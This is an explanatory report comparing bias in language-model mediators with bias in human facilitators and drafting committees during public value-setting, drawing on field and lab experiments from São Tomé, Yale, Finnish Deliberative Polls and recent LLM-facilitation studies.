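# Bias in AI mediators compared with bias in human facilitators and drafting committees

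## What is a mediator's bias, and what should it be compared with?

Value-setting means deciding, with input from the public or a group, which rules and priorities an AI system should follow. AI developers do it when they survey people about how a model should behave, and governments do it when they consult citizens before regulating one. Someone has to run the discussions, read the comments and write the final text. A mediator is any person or model that does any of this work. Until recently, mediators were people, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of the job. Both human and AI mediators can bias the result.

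### From 1,000 opinions to one rule

Suppose a company needs a rule for what its AI model should do when a user asks it to write a one-sided essay for a political campaign. Some people think the model should write it, as it would any other essay. Others think a machine with millions of users should stay out of campaigning. The company asks 1,000 people for their views, and a few months later it adds one paragraph to the document that governs the model's behaviour.

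The wording of a question can introduce bias before anyone has answered. "Should the model help citizens make their case?" and "Should the model produce propaganda?" describe the same essay. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of polls. Without an AI mediator, the company's policy staff or a polling firm writes the question and chooses the examples that people see. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the prompts its staff picked shaped the feedback in an exercise with about 1,000 people.

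If the participants then meet in small groups, a facilitator runs the live discussion. This person, usually a professional moderator or a trained volunteer, decides whose remarks to follow up on and when the group has reached agreement.

There are too many written comments for one reader to hold in mind, so a condenser sorts or summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes facilitators writing these summaries in citizens' assemblies, where residents chosen by lot deliberate on a public question. Thousands of online contributions would need teams of trained facilitators to read, categorise and distil them, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes using models instead. If the condenser folds an argument into a broader theme, the next person in the process may never see that argument.

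The drafter writes the text that the company adopts. From the same summary, a drafter could write either "The model may write persuasive political essays" or "The model may write persuasive political essays if it notes the opposing case." Company lawyers, policy staff or an expert committee normally do the drafting. Executives or officials usually choose among several drafts, though they could let the participants vote.

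### How a language model comes to have a tilt

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text, using a vast quantity of human writing. Its developer then has people rate or rank its answers, and trains it further so that answers like the favoured ones become more likely. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) traces political tilt to both steps. The writing and the ratings come from people with opinions, and whoever selects this data can skew it, often by accident and sometimes on purpose. The model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it receives before the participants' words. The same model mediates differently when told to "help the group reach consensus" than when told to "draw out disagreement".

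A purpose-built system has more places where bias can enter. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to find common ground in small groups, uses one model to write a set of candidate statements (32, for instance) and another to predict how each participant would rank them. A voting rule then picks the winner from the predicted rankings. If no candidate expresses a minority's view, the winning statement won't either, however the candidates are ranked. If the predicting model misreads people who write in non-standard English, the vote uses the wrong rankings for them. The voting rule determines how much weight a minority gets, though at least anyone can read the rule. Tessler and colleagues discuss all of these risks. A human committee faces much the same ones, since its members also think up drafts, guess what the public would accept, and decide by vote or seniority.

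### Shared bias, individual bias and noise

One formula separates the ways in which a result can drift from what the participants think:

recorded outcome = participants' view + shared bias + individual bias + noise

In this example, the campaign-essay rule can fall anywhere from 0 (the model always refuses) to 100 (it always writes the essay), and the participants' view is at 60. Two human drafters and one language model each write a rule from the same comments. The figures are invented.

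| Mediator and occasion | Participants' view | Shared bias | Individual bias | Noise | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter A, Monday | 60 | +3 | +8 | −2 | 69 |
| Drafter A, Thursday | 60 | +3 | +8 | +1 | 72 |
| Drafter B, Monday | 60 | +3 | −7 | +1 | 57 |
| Model, first run | 60 | −5 | 0 | +1 | 56 |
| Model, second run | 60 | −5 | 0 | −1 | 54 |

Shared bias is common to all mediators of a kind. Drafters A and B both lean 3 points towards permission, perhaps because they trained in the same sort of policy office, and a hundred more drafters from such offices would lean the same way. Individual bias is specific to one mediator. A is fond of free-speech arguments and B worries about propaganda. The average of these individual biases shrinks when many independent mediators share the work. Noise is the variation that occurs when the same mediator handles the same material on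 different occasions, and it accounts for the whole difference between A's rules on Monday and Thursday.

The model's tilt is entirely in the shared column because every copy of one model with one prompt leans the same way. If several different models were used, part of that −5 would move to the individual column. The split therefore depends on which mediators are grouped together, and it makes sense to group the ones that would actually be used.

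Human judgments can be very noisy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that when software developers estimated the same task on two separate days, their figures differed by 71% on average. They use "noise" more broadly than the formula does, and include a study of randomly assigned asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Under the formula, that gap is mostly individual bias, since each judge would presumably lean the same way the next week. Models also vary between runs, and Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer, which matters when a company adopts a rule from a single run.

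The formula simplifies real life and can miss a consistent bias. If a mediator always favours the larger group, the outcome moves up when most participants want permission and down when most want refusal. Over many questions, the average tilt can be near zero even though the minority lost something every time.

### Why the participants' view is so hard to observe

Nobody can fill in the table's first column for a real consultation, partly because there is no good time to measure people's opinions. Many people have no settled opinion on AI-written campaign essays until someone asks, and by then the wording of the question has influenced their answer. Discussion also gives people reasons to change their minds. A poll taken beforehand misses those changes, while a poll taken afterward measures opinions that a facilitator has already influenced.

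A mediator's result also depends on how it combines participants' views. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 participants want the model to write the essay and 400 want it to refuse. On a scale from 0 (refuse) to 100 (write), the group's view is 100 by majority rule and 60 by averaging. A rule that keeps the unhappiest participant as close as possible to the result gives 50. Builders of AI mediators have to make this choice openly. Tessler and colleagues recount that researchers working on a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried formulas ranging from equal weight for everyone to weight only for the most dissenting person. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, argue that when people disagree about what decisions such as hiring and university admissions should aim at, there may be no correct answer apart from their preferences. Some of what one observer calls a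 mediator's bias is therefore a disagreement about how to combine participants' views.

Fisher and colleagues argue that a moderate position is still a political position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, if a company made no rule about campaign essays, its model would continue to handle them as it already does, which one camp would like better than the other. Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that a system can only approximate it.

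Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this problem with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see whether the shots scatter but not whether they are off centre. In the table above, the model's results, 56 and 54, scatter less than the people's, 69, 72 and 57. If the participants' view is 60, though, the typical human drafter, at 63, is closer to it than the model, at 55. If their view is 54, the model is almost exactly right. The recorded outcomes are consistent with both cases.

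### What researchers measure instead

The cleanest substitute is to give similar groups different mediators and compare the outcomes. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2011) reports a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe that did this. This method measures the mediator effect, which is the difference in outcome caused by having one mediator rather than another with similar participants. Any bias the mediators share cancels out. Comparing A with B often enough will show the 15-point difference between their individual biases, but not the 3 points of bias they have in common. Comparing human drafters with the model would show the 8-point gap between 63 and 55, but not which of them was more biased.

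Another option is to compare mediated groups with groups that have no mediator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 675 people discuss, in groups of three and for five minutes a round, how to divide real money among charities. A Google model facilitated some rounds, under one of two prompts, and the other rounds had no facilitator. The model did not significantly change how far the groups agreed, but it did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less than in unfacilitated rounds under one prompt and 3.8 points less under the other. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with nine charities and two prompts some chance findings are likely, but the reported significance level (below 0.001) is strict enough to survive a correction for 18 comparisons. The unfacilitated groups are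 not a neutral baseline, however, because some people talk more than others even without a facilitator. Condensing and drafting have no such baseline, because if nobody does the work there is no summary or draft to compare.

Researchers can also ask people whether the result represents them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote down an opinion and then rated an AI-written summary from 1 to 5 on measures including neutrality and how well it represented them. People know their own views best, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a summary treats everyone else fairly. These raters had also not written the comments that the models summarised, so a low score could mean that nobody in the original pool had made the rater's point. Tessler and colleagues worry that a system tuned for approval in very large groups would produce short, bland statements.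 Approval can also rise without a change in the process. In the charity experiment, participants preferred having the model there and many praised it for including everyone, yet Parisi and colleagues found that speaking turns were no more evenly spread than before.

Comment sorting is usually judged by agreement with a second reader. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a British government tool that generates a list of themes for a consultation and assigns each response to them. When 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, the tool's assignments matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched one another's. For a different consultation, on water, the government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports agreement scores of 0.79 and 0.82 between the tool and people, compared with 0.74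 between two people, where 1 is a perfect match. These results make it hard to argue that the tool sorts comments very differently from people, but they can't reveal a bias that the tool and the reviewers share. They also don't test the list of themes itself, and if the list omits an argument, both the tool and the reviewers will miss it.

### Comparing a model with the people who would do the job

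Any mediator looks bad compared with a perfectly neutral one. In a 1969 passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which an analyst finds a gap between an existing arrangement and an ideal and concludes that the arrangement has failed. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare arrangements that could really exist, using the ideal as a standard for measuring each one.

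Cowgill and Tucker likewise treat existing human decisions as a reasonable starting point for judging bias in AI. Mathematical results show that no procedure can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. This applies to people too, but their decisions are harder to inspect, so a longer list of published faults in models may reflect easier testing as much as worse behaviour. One objection is that this comparison makes poor human practice the standard. Cowgill and Tucker reply that firms developing AI have no natural economic reason to stop at slightly better than human. That is plausible for lending, where a more accurate prediction earns money, but less so for value-setting, where a more faithful summary of the public's comments may earn nothing. Demsetz's ruler answers the objection better, because it can show that both options fall short.

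Comparing an AI mediator with the worst human is as misleading as comparing it with a perfect one. A hypothetical model that admitted 40% of asylum seekers would look harsh next to the judge who admitted 88% and generous next to the one who admitted 5%. Applicants do not choose their judge, so the fair comparison is with the average and spread of admission rates across all the judges.

The realistic alternative to an AI mediator also depends on the job. Governments give the work of condensing large numbers of opinions to teams, so an AI that does this work should be compared with a team that has a deadline and whose members sort the same comment differently. Tessler and colleagues write that a human could not aggregate 1,000 opinions, which may be true of one person working alone. Parisi and colleagues note that hardly anyone would hire a professional facilitator for a five-minute group discussion,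 so there the model should be compared with having no facilitator. For the campaign-essay rule, a model would replace the company's own policy staff as drafter, and their employer has an interest in what the rule permits.

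## How much do human facilitators change what groups decide?

In 2004 the United Nations Development Programme organised a National Forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off Central Africa, to discuss the country's economic priorities. Citizens met in 148 groups, and each group answered twelve questions. The organisers picked 41 discussion leaders at random from a pool of public officials and civil society leaders, then assigned them to meetings by lottery. This random assignment let Humphreys and colleagues estimate how much a group's answers depended on its leader.

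### What the lottery revealed in São Tomé

Without random assignment, a convener might send an agricultural official to farming villages. If those villages then asked for irrigation, nobody could tell whether the idea came from the official or the villagers. Assigning leaders by lottery prevents this deliberate matching. Suppose leader X runs four meetings that all put roads first, and leader Y runs four that all put schools first. Either X and Y happened to draw unusual groups or they influenced the answers, and a statistical test can show how likely such a pattern would be by chance alone.

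The size of a leader effect is the share of the variation in groups' answers that is explained by who led them. It is 0 if groups with the same leader differ as much as groups with different leaders, and 1 if groups with the same leader always give the same answer. Humphreys and colleagues found that leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation on many of the questions.

The researchers also checked whether differences between places could explain the leaders' apparent influence. After they accounted for each meeting's location, leaders still had a statistically significant effect on nine of the twelve questions at the 10% level, and on seven at the 5% level. If leaders had no influence, about one question in twelve would reach the 10% level by chance. Some leaders went to meetings other than those the lottery assigned them, so the researchers also prepared a version of the data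 based on the assigned leaders.

What does a third of the variation mean in terms of power over a group? Humphreys and colleagues work through a simplified case with two options. Let q be the chance that a group would choose the first option if its leader did not interfere, and let α be the share of leaders who favour that option. A leader who dislikes the group's choice manages to reverse it with probability β. These assumptions give:

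share explained = α(1 − α)β² / p(1 − p), where p = (1 − β)q + αβ

Here p is the overall chance that a meeting ends with the first option. If groups and leaders both split evenly, the formula reduces to β². In that case, if the share explained is one third, leaders could reverse 58% of the choices they disliked. They would dislike only half of the choices, so about 29% of all outcomes would change. The researchers show that β is never smaller than the share explained, whatever the values of q and α.

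The published third may overstate the leaders' effect. Each leader ran only three or four meetings on average, so leaders would seem to differ even if none of them had any influence. With 41 leaders and 148 groups, chance alone would produce an average share of about 27%. If the published third is a raw figure, not corrected for chance, the real leader effect on such a question is closer to 8%. A raw share of 50% would correspond to about 31%. The significance tests do allow for chance, so the finding that leaders mattered is more secure than the finding that they accounted for a third of the variation. An 8% effect would still be meaningful, because in the evenly split case leaders could reverse 29% of the choices they disliked.

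### Did the groups move towards their leaders' own opinions?

A leader can change a group's answer without steering it towards a personal preference, for instance by boring participants so much that they stop contributing. To look for steering, the researchers asked 19 of the leaders for their own views on the questions and found that groups' answers tended to match their leaders' views.

Humphreys and colleagues questioned the leaders about a week after the meetings, so the groups might already have persuaded them. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, think this unlikely, because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Humphreys and colleagues also find the idea convoluted but say they cannot rule it out. A bigger limitation may be that 22 of the 41 leaders are missing from this part of the study.

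The leader's gender had a strong effect on two questions, and age on another two, in a conservative test that used only each leader's average result. In those cases the trait explained 10% to 20% of the variation. The test had just 30 to 40 observations per question, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

The leaders also reported the conclusions of the discussions they ran, which made them condensers, in the previous section's terms, as well as facilitators. A leader who wanted more spending on schools could persuade the group, or could hear agreement where others would have heard a split. Interviews with individual citizens hint that private opinions moved less than the recorded answers did. Only the average preferred tax rate changed significantly in one direction, falling from 16% to 11%, and the median stayed at 10%. But the effects of leaders who pushed in opposite directions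 would cancel out in these averages, and people may have changed their minds during the meeting and changed them back soon afterwards. Humphreys and colleagues suggest that future experiments separate moderating from reporting.

### A scripted push in a Yale classroom

Spada and Vreeland tested what happens when a facilitator takes a side, which the researchers chose in advance. In 2007 they let the 107 students in a Yale politics course vote on their own coursework. The students first voted for either three short papers or one short and one long paper, then for either a single cumulative final exam or a midterm and a final that covered only the later lectures. The results were binding, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

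The students met in 24 groups of four to six and discussed each question for 15 minutes before a secret ballot. Twelve graduate students moderated. The researchers randomly assigned the moderator of each discussion to stay neutral or to favour one option. Moderators assigned to favour an option read out three short statements, at the start, the middle and the end. In one script for the short papers, the moderator said that two good three-page papers might take less time than one of eight pages. In the opposing script, the moderator said that having ideas is the hardest part, and that three papers need three ideas. Apart from reading the script, these moderators could only nod or shake their heads, and several said afterwards that they felt paralysed.

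Spada and Vreeland (2010), in *Participatory Decision Making*, counted how often students changed their position between an initial survey and the vote. With a neutral moderator, 17% did. When the moderator argued for an option the student didn't already favour, 38% did, and when the moderator argued for the student's existing choice, nobody did.

Those percentages mix students who were likely to change anyway with students who weren't. An undecided student almost has to change in order to vote, and no undecided student could be in the last group, because a moderator can't defend a choice that the student hasn't made. Students who started with the less popular option were also far more likely to give it up. The working paper's raw counts make it possible to separate them:

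| Student's starting position | Neutral moderator | Moderator argued for change | Moderator argued against change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular option | 1 of 69 changed | 10 of 49 changed | 0 of 53 changed |
| Less popular option | 6 of 13 changed | 7 of 8 changed | 0 of 5 changed |
| Undecided | 8 of 8 changed | 8 of 9 changed | no such students |
| All | 15 of 90 (17%) | 25 of 66 (38%) | 0 of 58 (0%) |

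The 0% is much less striking here because 53 of the 58 students in that column already held the popular view, and such students hardly ever changed under a neutral moderator either. The first row gives better evidence. When the moderator argued against the popular option, 10 of its 49 supporters abandoned it, compared with 1 of 69 under a neutral moderator. Three brief statements did have an effect, mostly by leading some supporters of the majority option to abandon it.

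The votes showed a similar pattern. In the neutral groups, 17% of students voted for the long paper, compared with 37.5% in groups where the moderator argued for it. In the exam vote, support for the midterm option was 94% in the neutral groups and 74% where the moderator opposed it. The moderators did not come close to overturning the majority in either vote, but a shift of 20 percentage points would decide many closer votes.

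The 20-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 41 points. Even that interval may be too narrow, because students in the same group heard the same moderator and classmates. The 32 students whose moderator favoured the long paper sat in only about seven groups, and one persuasive student could have moved several votes. The 2010 analysis allowed for this grouping, and the effect of the push towards the long paper was still significant at the 5% level.

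In some groups, the experiment also required that every student have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, a rule many facilitators would regard as neutral. In the first vote, this raised support for the less popular option by 17 points, nearly as much as open advocacy by the moderator did. It had no significant effect in the second vote, where there were very few dissenters to protect. If the first result is real, a facilitator with no opinion about coursework could still shift the outcome by deciding how people take turns.

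### Why the two results can't go on one scale

How much a facilitator biases an outcome depends on how strongly the facilitator favors one side and how far the group follows. At Yale, Spada and Vreeland scripted the moderators' bias and measured how far students followed it. The moderators' real opinions had little influence, and the researchers found no differences between the twelve individual moderators. The result therefore can't show how often or how strongly real facilitators favor one side.

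In São Tomé, the leaders brought their own leanings, skills and habits, and the researchers measured how much the results differed from leader to leader. This measure covers both parts of the process together, but it shows only how much results varied, so a third of the variation can't be compared with a shift of 20 percentage points. It also leaves out any bias that all the leaders shared.

The facilitators in both studies also differed from those a government or an AI company would normally hire. The leaders in São Tomé were prominent citizens and officials, and some presumably cared about how the country spent its money. The Yale moderators took sides because the researchers told them to. Spada and Vreeland still argue that their estimate is probably too low for many real consultations, because their students understood the issue and mostly had firm preferences, and the moderators had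 no power over anyone's grade. In 2009 one of them sat in on weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to set the city's spending priorities, and saw moderators shout, interrupt and manipulate the agenda. The moderators also warned participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

That is a fair argument about Porto Alegre, but the Yale figure could just as well be too high for a consultation with professional facilitators who try not to influence anyone.

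### Does training make a facilitator neutral?

In *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Huttunen notes that people generally expect facilitators to be impartial. Huttunen surveyed 20 professional and non-professional facilitators who worked at a large Finnish event in November 2023. The survey covers how they saw their tasks and rated the discussions, so it can show what they believe about their role but not whether they biased the results.

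Impartiality can also conflict with a facilitator's other duties. A facilitator who interrupts a dominant speaker, or waits in silence for a shy one, changes which arguments the group hears. Most people would call that good facilitation, but it favours those who would otherwise have stayed quiet. RIFS (2024), a research institute in Potsdam, points out that nobody has defined what "appropriate facilitation" entails, and that the quality of services varies. Facilitators may also use the method they know best, even where it doesn't suit the purpose.

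Researchers in Magdeburg, Germany, compared facilitation methods by asking three groups of residents how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. They recruited the 17 participants mostly through random invitations. One group of five had instructions and templates but no facilitator. A second group, of seven, worked with a professional facilitator who mixed plenary discussion, small groups and individual tasks. The third group, of five, used dynamic facilitation, in which participants speak to the facilitator one at a time while the facilitator writes their ideas on charts.

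People in the dynamic group took longer turns, interrupted less and reported hearing the widest range of perspectives, but they also found it hardest to get their ideas into the process. The mixed-method group was the most willing to work with others on the city's future. In the group without a facilitator, one man proposed a procedure at the start, acted as moderator and did 31% of the talking.

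Facilitation made less difference to who spoke than one might expect. The distribution of speaking time looked similar in all three groups, and in each the two people who spoke least were women. This is weak evidence because there was only one group per method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effects of the facilitator or the particular residents who attended. The comparison also covered only how people talked and how they felt about it, not whether either professional pulled the recommendations towards a personal preference.

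Deliberative Polls offer much larger samples. In each poll, a roughly representative group of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups and questions experts. The organisers survey the participants before and after. According to Spada and Vreeland, the professional moderators are told to be neutral and not to force consensus.

J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises three American experiments on this model, with 3,128 people in 330 groups. The researchers randomly assigned participants and moderators to groups. In the second and third experiments, which together had about 2,400 participants, they also randomly varied how actively the moderator intervened. Active and passive moderation led to the same opinions. This is the most reassuring evidence available about moderators who keep their views to themselves,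 and the sample is more than twenty times the size of the Yale class.

This comparison tests only whether active moderation changes average opinion, so it could miss the biases of individual moderators. If half the moderators lean left and half lean right, active moderation could drive the groups apart without changing their average opinion. To detect these biases, researchers would have to compare moderators one by one, as in São Tomé, or check whether opinions in the active groups were more spread out.

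### Leanings that come with the profession

Training might even create a bias. Spada and Vreeland suggest that professional moderators may prefer consensus because they have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the day. They offer this as a possible explanation for why people often become more extreme after talking in laboratory groups, which had no moderators, but not in Deliberative Polls, which did.

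There is some experimental evidence that facilitators affect what groups decide. When like-minded people discussed an issue under a trained facilitator who upheld rules of discussion, they polarised less than similar people with no facilitator. The rules may have caused this, whatever the facilitator wanted. Many people would welcome less polarisation, but if a group is really divided after hearing the arguments, as people might be on whether an AI model should discuss abortion, a mediator who softens the division has changed the result.

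A political lean among facilitators is harder to establish. At a three-day Deliberative Poll before the 2009 European Parliament elections, participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union than a control group. Facilitators who shared those views could have produced such a shift, but so could the briefing papers, the experts or good arguments. The researchers tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, pressure to conform and the influence of other people at the event, but none was satisfactory.

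Skilled facilitators who favor one side may sway more people than less skilled ones do. In the Yale experiment, moderators who rated their own ability as high changed the position of 18 of the 37 students they tried to persuade, while those who rated it as moderate changed 7 of 29. This is weak evidence, because the ratings are subjective and the researchers did not assign ability at random. Training could make facilitators less inclined to take sides while making any remaining bias more influential.

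None of these studies measures the directional bias of trained professionals who are trying to be neutral. A study that did would need to record the professionals' opinions before the event, randomly assign each of them to several groups, and check whether the groups moved towards their facilitator's opinions. The São Tomé study comes closest, but its leaders were not professionals and gave their opinions after the event.

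Even that design would miss a bias shared by the whole profession. To detect that, researchers would also need groups with a different kind of mediator. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe a Finnish Deliberative Poll that randomly assigned 671 people to discussions moderated by a human in person, by a human online, or by an automated system online. Their abstract gives no results, only their predictions that opinions would become more progressive on average and would shift by the same amount under all three arrangements.

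## How much do AI facilitators change what groups decide?

The results of the Finnish experiment matched its organisers' prediction. In a later abstract under the same main title, Herne and Grönlund report that opinions moved in the same direction whether people or software moderated the discussions. The amount of change differed slightly, but they conclude that the type of moderation made no overall difference. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that participants came to favour a more liberal drug policy and became less keen on cheaper fuel.

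This result helps interpret the 2009 European poll, where participants became greener and more liberal, possibly because of the facilitators' own views. The Finnish groups' views on cannabis moved the same way when software replaced the human moderator, so the moderators' opinions probably did not cause the shift there. The briefing papers and the experts could still have caused it, because all the groups had the same ones.

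### What the automated moderator does

The Finnish software was the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-call system that more than 30,000 people have used. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, who built it, describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue, a timer limits each turn, and private messages prompt people who have been quiet. The screen shows arguments the organisers checked in advance, and the software can suggest the ones the group has discussed least. It doesn't summarise the discussion, correct false statements or take a position.

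The human moderators had a similarly narrow job. According to the Finnish-language report by Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, they attended four training sessions and were told to step in only if the conversation stalled, one person dominated, someone stayed silent or someone was disrespectful.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of applying the same few rules. With 237 people in the automated groups and 434 in the others, it is good evidence that software can take over this restrained role without changing the average result. Like the American comparison of active and passive moderators, it could miss individual biases that cancel out in the average. It also provides little evidence about a language model that writes its own contributions.

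Other tests of the platform had similar results. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) found that a Japanese Deliberative Poll on the platform performed on par with an earlier in-person one on a very similar topic. Different people attended the two events, so this is weaker evidence than the Finnish lottery. Gelauff and colleagues also report that a randomised, audio-only study in Nepal mostly reproduced the Finnish findings.

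### Dividing real money with a language model

In charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, language models wrote their own messages in a group's text chat, a much larger role than managing a queue. Each group of three completed three rounds. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three of the nine charities, discussed it for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The researchers paid out $7,200 according to the final divisions, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

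In the first study, which had 204 participants, a different model facilitated each round: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku or GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short prompt, which asked them to help the group agree on an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, compared no facilitation with two styles of facilitation by Gemini. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and pointed out common ground. The "principles" facilitator stepped in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing before anyone had given a reason. Both prompts told the model to be neutral and introduce no ideas of its own.

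On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 28.9 points during unfacilitated discussions, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. These differences were not statistically significant. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

The Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points under the principles facilitator and by 3.8 under the summarising one. The charity received about 11% of the second study's payout, which works out at roughly a third of the budget in the rounds where it appeared, so with a fall of 5.5 points it lost about a sixth of its money.

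The estimate is less certain than its significance level of 0.001 implies. Only about 75 groups discussed the charity under each condition, and since most groups ended close to agreement, a group's three members provided little more information than one member would. If the test treated the members as independent, the correct significance level would be near 0.06. The researchers also compared final allocations rather than changes from the initial ones, so if the facilitated groups happened to like the charity less from the start, that difference would look like steering by the facilitator.

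The size of the shift is probably also an overestimate, because the largest of 18 estimates is usually inflated by chance. In the first study, Gemini appeared to raise an animal welfare charity's share, but that study had no unfacilitated rounds for comparison. The experiments give good reason to look for steering elsewhere, but they are a poor basis for estimating its usual size.

### How a neutral summary could steer a group

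Parisi and colleagues suggest that a model offering no opinions can move money away from a charity by repeating unusual proposals, which makes them more influential. People judging an amount tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose three people propose giving a charity 40%, 35% and 10% of the budget. The facilitator writes, "We have proposals ranging from 10% to 40%." That is accurate, but it makes 10% look like one end of a reasonable range and 25% look like the natural compromise. The average proposal was 28%, and two of the three people wanted at least 35%.

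The transcripts offer some support for this explanation. Parisi and colleagues found that facilitators often restated the splits participants proposed, and in one transcript Gemini combined a group's preferences into a 50/50/0 split. The shifts also tended to be larger for charities people disagreed about more, as one would expect if unusual proposals caused them.

Anchoring explains other results less well. The summarising facilitator should have restated more proposals, yet the estimated shift was larger under the principles facilitator, though that difference may be due to chance. Anchoring could also move a charity's share in either direction, since repeating a proposal of 80% should raise it and repeating one of 10% should lower it. If anchoring explains why the Global Fund for Women lost money on average, either the unusual proposals for its share were mostly low or the model repeated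 the low ones more often. Researchers could test this directly by running the same facilitator with and without permission to repeat numbers.

If anchoring is the cause, telling a model to be neutral won't prevent it, because even an accurate summary can anchor a group. A human facilitator who writes every proposal on a flip chart might steer a group in the same way.

### Would participants notice?

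Participants praised the models for including everyone, but their ratings just after each round don't show that they felt more included. Their average agreement that they "felt heard and understood" was 4.5 on a 5-point scale without a facilitator and 4.4 with either style. The principles facilitator made 251 invitations for quiet members to speak, but this didn't even out the turns. Facilitated groups also wrote slightly fewer messages themselves, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

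In the first study, participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least. It posted about two messages per discussion, while the other models posted five or six, and its groups wrote the most themselves. People may have preferred a more visibly active facilitator. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a facilitator included everyone and no evidence that it avoided influencing the result.

Participants' perceptions can also differ from measured effects in the opposite direction. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot in ten-minute chats about using AI in healthcare. Three times per discussion, a language model checked which arguments from a prepared list were missing, and the bot posted one at random. In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 without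 it. In most versions of the second experiment, participants rated the discussion as less representative with the bot, even though the range of arguments had not narrowed.

Vuk and colleagues did not test whether the bot changed anyone's opinion. If it did, the list of arguments would matter more than the model, because random selection gives no listed argument an advantage but cannot include one that is missing. The researchers wrote the list from a survey of 66 experts, so people would be responsible for much of any bias. The same applies to the arguments that organisers load into Stanford's platform.

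### A language model against untrained people

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared AI facilitators with human ones, which Parisi and colleagues did not do. The researchers randomly divided 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five members who had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a single written reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in that role. The human and AI facilitators received the same core instructions, which were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons.

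The groups faced a hidden-profile task, in which the best option looks best only if members pool what they know. Each city was described by ten facts. If each good fact counts as one point and each bad fact as minus one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on every member's sheet Myloria came first with 3 points while Eldoron had 1 or 2. A group that voted on first impressions would therefore choose Myloria, even though the full set of facts favored Eldoron.

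A consultation can have the same structure as the city task. If one participant knows that a proposed rule would make an AI model useless to blind people, the group needs that person to say so. Unlike a consultation, the city task has a best answer, at least under simple scoring, so researchers can check whether a facilitator brings groups closer to it.

| Result | No facilitator | Written reminder | Untrained person | GPT-4o |
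|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts shared, compared with no facilitator | n/a | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o drew out more facts than any of the alternatives, including about 2.5 more facts than the human facilitators. One likely reason is that it addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, almost a quarter of whom never did so. Participants rated the model as better at eliciting and summarising information, but also as more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for a person.

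The extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the model did not change how groups used what they knew. Alsobay and colleagues found that a group's choice depended much more on what members said about Myloria than on what they said about Eldoron, perhaps because everyone had started out preferring Myloria.

The differences in the table's last row are not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out real differences. Groups with GPT-4o chose the best city 7 percentage points less often than groups with a human facilitator. With 70 groups of each kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 points less often to 7 points more often, so GPT-4o could have made decisions considerably worse or slightly better.

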